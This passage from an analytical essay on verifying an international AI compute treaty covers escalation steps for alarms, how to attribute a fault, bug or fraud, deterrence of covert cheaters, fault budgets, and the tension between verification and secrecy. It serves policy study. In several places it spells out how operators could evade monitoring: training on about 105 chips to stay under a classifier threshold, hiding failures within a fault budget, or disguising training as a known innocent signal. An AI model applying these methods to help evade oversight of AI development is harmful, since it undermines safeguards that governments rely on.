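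Some violations, such as crediting real chatbot answers to the wrong chips, may be detectable only by the classifier. A rule that required two methods to agree would miss every such violation. An inspectorate should therefore let a single flag trigger steps that take few resources, but require agreement for steps that take many.

### The steps of an inquiry

When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving to focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a precautionary pause. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets out what governments can do after that. Combined with the methods in Article VII, these proposals give roughly the following sequence.

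| Step | Evidence it adds | What could end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Stored readings from the same sensor and its neighbors | The sensor was faulty |
| Operator's explanation | A specific claim about what the chips ran | Nothing yet, because the claim needs checking |
| Comparison with other records | Power, traffic hashes, camera images and repair logs for the same minutes | The records confirm the explanation, or too little chip time is unexplained |
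| Targeted rerun | Whether the declared work gives the declared output | The output matches and the work accounts for the chips' time |
| Short-notice inspection | The state of the wiring, seals, sensors and disks | Inspectors find an innocent physical cause |
| Suspension of the chips | Proof that any violation on them has stopped | The operator accounts for the chips' past use |
| Referral to governments | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Governments accept the explanation or agree that there was a violation |

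The recheck should use stored readings as well as new ones, because an operator that noticed the alarm could stop the prohibited work before the next measurement. The inspectorate should also keep a record of the alarms it dismisses, because ten unexplained alarms from the same rack would be stronger evidence than one.

The operator's explanation is useful mainly because the inspectorate can test it. The operator should commit to it before learning which records the inspectorate will examine. An innocent explanation might be that an engineer ran an unscheduled test or that an emergency forced the site to depart from its declared work.

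The comparison with other records can end an inquiry even if some chip use remains unexplained. Scher and Thiergart expect an operator's key argument to be that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If the use of 32 chips is unexplained for a day, 768 chip-hours are unverified, while a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 278,000. The inspectorate could close that case but add the 768 chip-hours to a running total for the site, so that an operator couldn't build up a violation from many small gaps.

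A targeted rerun works like a random one, except that the inspectorate chooses the chips and minutes that raised the alarm. It can run many more checks there than it could across the whole site. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of such investigations also gives operators a reason to keep careful records. If the results are still unclear, the two sides could let the sealed computers report more than "match" or "no match", though even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm.

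Inspectors already at the site could examine the hardware within minutes. At a sensitive site with restricted access, a government might have to request a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues propose giving the host country 24 hours to grant access and capping these inspections at 20 a year in each country. A country with a hundred sensitive sites would reach that limit quickly unless the earlier steps settled nearly every alarm.

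Suspension doesn't require proof, because Article VII lets the inspectorate order a shutdown when it lacks sufficient assurance. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in a separate calculation. At that price, suspension would cost about $18,500 a day for the 48 servers of the slow run and $4.8 million a day for the whole site.

The order of the steps should also depend on the number of chips involved. Under Article XI of the November draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. In five days, the slow run would do 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the treaty's limit, while the whole reference site would do 43 times the limit. If an alarm covers much of a site, the inspectorate should therefore suspend the chips before hearing the explanation.

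### Fault, bug or fraud

A failed check doesn't reveal its cause. If a rerun doesn't match the operator's record, a hardware fault may have corrupted the original result, the checking software may have made a mistake, or the operator may have invented the record. Determining which of these happened is called the attribution problem.

Repeating the rerun on other equipment would expose a mistake in the first check. If the two reruns agree, the operator's record is wrong, though possibly for an innocent reason. Inspectors could then test neighboring records from the same chip. A stray error should affect only one record, whereas most would fail if the operator had invented an afternoon's work. A software bug should reappear whenever inspectors recreate the same conditions, which they could do with test data that contain no secrets.

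Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain a failed rerun. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found up to about one and about thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At the higher rate, counting each AI chip as one device, the reference site would have an error about every two weeks. Chips contain several memory components, so errors might be several times more frequent. But if the inspectorate made 2,600 checks a day and each covered one second of one chip's work, the checks would cover less than one of the site's 2.4 million daily chip-hours, so they would almost never encounter such an error. Defective chips could fail more often, but inspectors could remove and test them.

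The cause of missing records is harder to establish. An operator may fail to answer the inspectorate's challenge because a disk crashed or because someone deliberately destroyed it, and the inspectorate may be unable to tell which. Requiring backups makes the operator responsible for the loss either way, but doesn't show which happened.

Classifier alarms provide even less evidence of fraud. Kimpson's monitor flags any undeclared work, and a higher score doesn't mean training is more likely. The monitor also flagged a program that calculated updates and discarded them all, so it produced no trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

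### Cheaters who have to stay hidden

An inspectorate may not need to catch every violation. Cryptographers distinguish an attacker who doesn't mind being caught from a covert adversary, who will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) credits this idea to Aumann and Lindell and presents a method that lets several parties compute something jointly and catches a cheater with probability 1/4. The method uses roughly twice the resources of a version that assumes everyone follows the rules.

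Whether a one-in-four chance deters a state depends on the stakes. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, and the probability of getting caught is d. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × L > (1 − d) × G.

With d at 1/4, the loss has to be more than three times the gain, or more than four times if the cheater keeps the gain after getting caught, for example because it has already copied the finished model. Repeated cheating is riskier, since a state that cheated ten times, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught each time, would have a 94% chance of getting caught at least once.

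This is the best reason to think imperfect methods could be enough. But d has to be the probability of a finding, which is lower than the probability of an alarm. If the methods detect 80% of violations but the inspectorate can attribute only 30% of those to cheating, d is 24%. Some governments might also expect a secret lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, in which case no plausible penalty would exceed the gain.

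Other states have to believe the finding before they will impose a penalty. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that, in the original idea, the party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. The paper adds a certificate that a victim can publish without revealing its own data and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A failed rerun, unlike a classifier's label, could provide similar proof if the operator had signed the false record and other governments could have the rerun repeated.

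### False alarms as excuses

The argument for deterrence depends on an alarm being likely to have consequences. If faulty software often causes false alarms, a cheater can blame it for a real one too.

In the classifier example, suppose the inspectorate investigates only when the count exceeds 1,095, about three standard deviations above the honest average. An operator could then train on about 105 chips without exceeding that threshold in a typical check, and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 110 days. Treating every flag as a violation would be no better, because false accusations would destroy the treaty.

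One remedy is to run the system at sites known to be honest and record what triggers an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues found that an AI chip's power management can produce a rhythm, and they expect some honest batch work to look like training too. They suggest keeping a list of known innocent signals for each site, as astronomers do when searching for gravitational waves. But a cheater who knew the list could try to make training resemble something on it.

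Inspectors should also be suspicious of a system that never raises an alarm. When Kimpson left idling out of all the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of the idle time, which made the mistake obvious. When idling was missing from the recordings used to define normal work but not from those used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms and missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with known training.

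Another remedy is a fault budget, an agreed number of unexplained failures that an operator may have before the inquiry escalates. Suppose the inspectorate makes 2,600 reruns a day, or 78,000 a month, and tests show that about five a month fail for innocent reasons. With a budget of 12 a month, an honest operator would exceed it in about 0.2% of months. A cheater could hide an average of seven extra failures, equivalent to cheating with about nine chips. The slow prohibited run would produce about 300 failures.

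The budget works much less well when there are few checks. At 26 reruns a day, the slow run would cause an average of three failures a month. If the inspectorate acted on any failure, it would miss 5% of such runs. If it excused one failure a month, it would miss 20% and need 41 reruns a day to get back to 5%.

It is therefore much more plausible to dismiss an alarm as one of many false ones when it comes from a classifier than when it comes from an exact rerun. This assumes that honest reruns rarely fail, which is less certain for training than for chatbot services.

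### Three inspections or seven

Every step of an inquiry also reveals something about the operator. Even an innocent operator has to explain what the flagged chips were doing, so each false alarm could force it to disclose a little more about its work.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks this problem reinforces itself. In *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considered an agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. More monitoring would give each side more assurance but expose more secrets, so each side would restrict what the other could see. Those restrictions would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement could cite to demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow again.

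Better technology doesn't necessarily break the cycle. Daley notes that a series of seemingly harmless reports could show how often a company runs experiments, and a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures and job advertisements, or store them until it had better software to analyze them. A state would have to consider these risks before agreeing to share anything.

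Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious locations. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, for which inspections were most needed.

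Neither number came from a technical calculation, and neither would have guaranteed that inspectors caught a secret test. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 suspicious events occurred each year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of picking it, and seven a 14% chance. Under the formula for covert adversaries, three inspections would deter a state if its loss from getting caught was more than about 16 times its gain. With seven, the loss would need to be more than about six times the gain. Whether that difference was worth four more visits by foreign inspectors was a political judgment.

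In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful about the tradeoff. Modern cryptography and secure hardware can run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result, whereas a human inspector may remember everything they see. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models but might not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. State secrets would need the added protection of a data center that both sides oversee.

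These tools could greatly reduce what each check reveals, which addresses much of the objection to routine monitoring. They help less when an alarm remains unexplained, because the two sides may then have to reveal more than the agreed result. They also can't determine how much doubt is acceptable.

### How much doubt, and who decides

The acceptable amount of doubt should depend on what the inspectorate is about to do. Suppose acting against an innocent operator would cost C and failing to act against a guilty one would cause harm H. Acting makes sense when the probability of a violation is greater than

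C ÷ (C + H).

A probability above 5% is enough to justify acting if H is 19 times C, but it has to exceed 50% if H and C are equal. Suspending 48 servers causes little disruption, so a fairly weak suspicion could justify it. Sanctions against a major power would require much stronger evidence.

Governments will disagree about H. A government that shares MIRI's belief that a prohibited model could lead to human extinction would act on a very small probability, while one that regards the model as an ordinary commercial product would want near-certainty. They could reach opposite decisions even if they accepted the same measurements and error rates.

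Daley describes a similar dispute about nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical that would be. Opponents of a test ban stressed that it was possible, while supporters stressed how hard it was and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI and warns that some demands for better verification will really be attempts to prevent an agreement.

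Under the November draft, the inspectorate judges whether it has enough assurance to let chips keep running. The Executive Council determines whether there was a violation, and can then require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make a state give up hardware. If the Council's consensus rule applies to these decisions, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

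Even if a finding were blocked, each country could reach its own conclusion, because the draft gives both of them all the inspectorate's data, unfiltered. Article XII also lets any party take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes and are normally a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews them, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand. So in practice, a single government could decide how much doubt to accept before using force.

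Daley proposes settling more of this in advance. The parties would agree on how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. A panel that both sides trusted would test the methods and publish its conclusions with margins of error, but keep secret the details of how the methods might be evaded. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that pace, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, before governments commit to positions.
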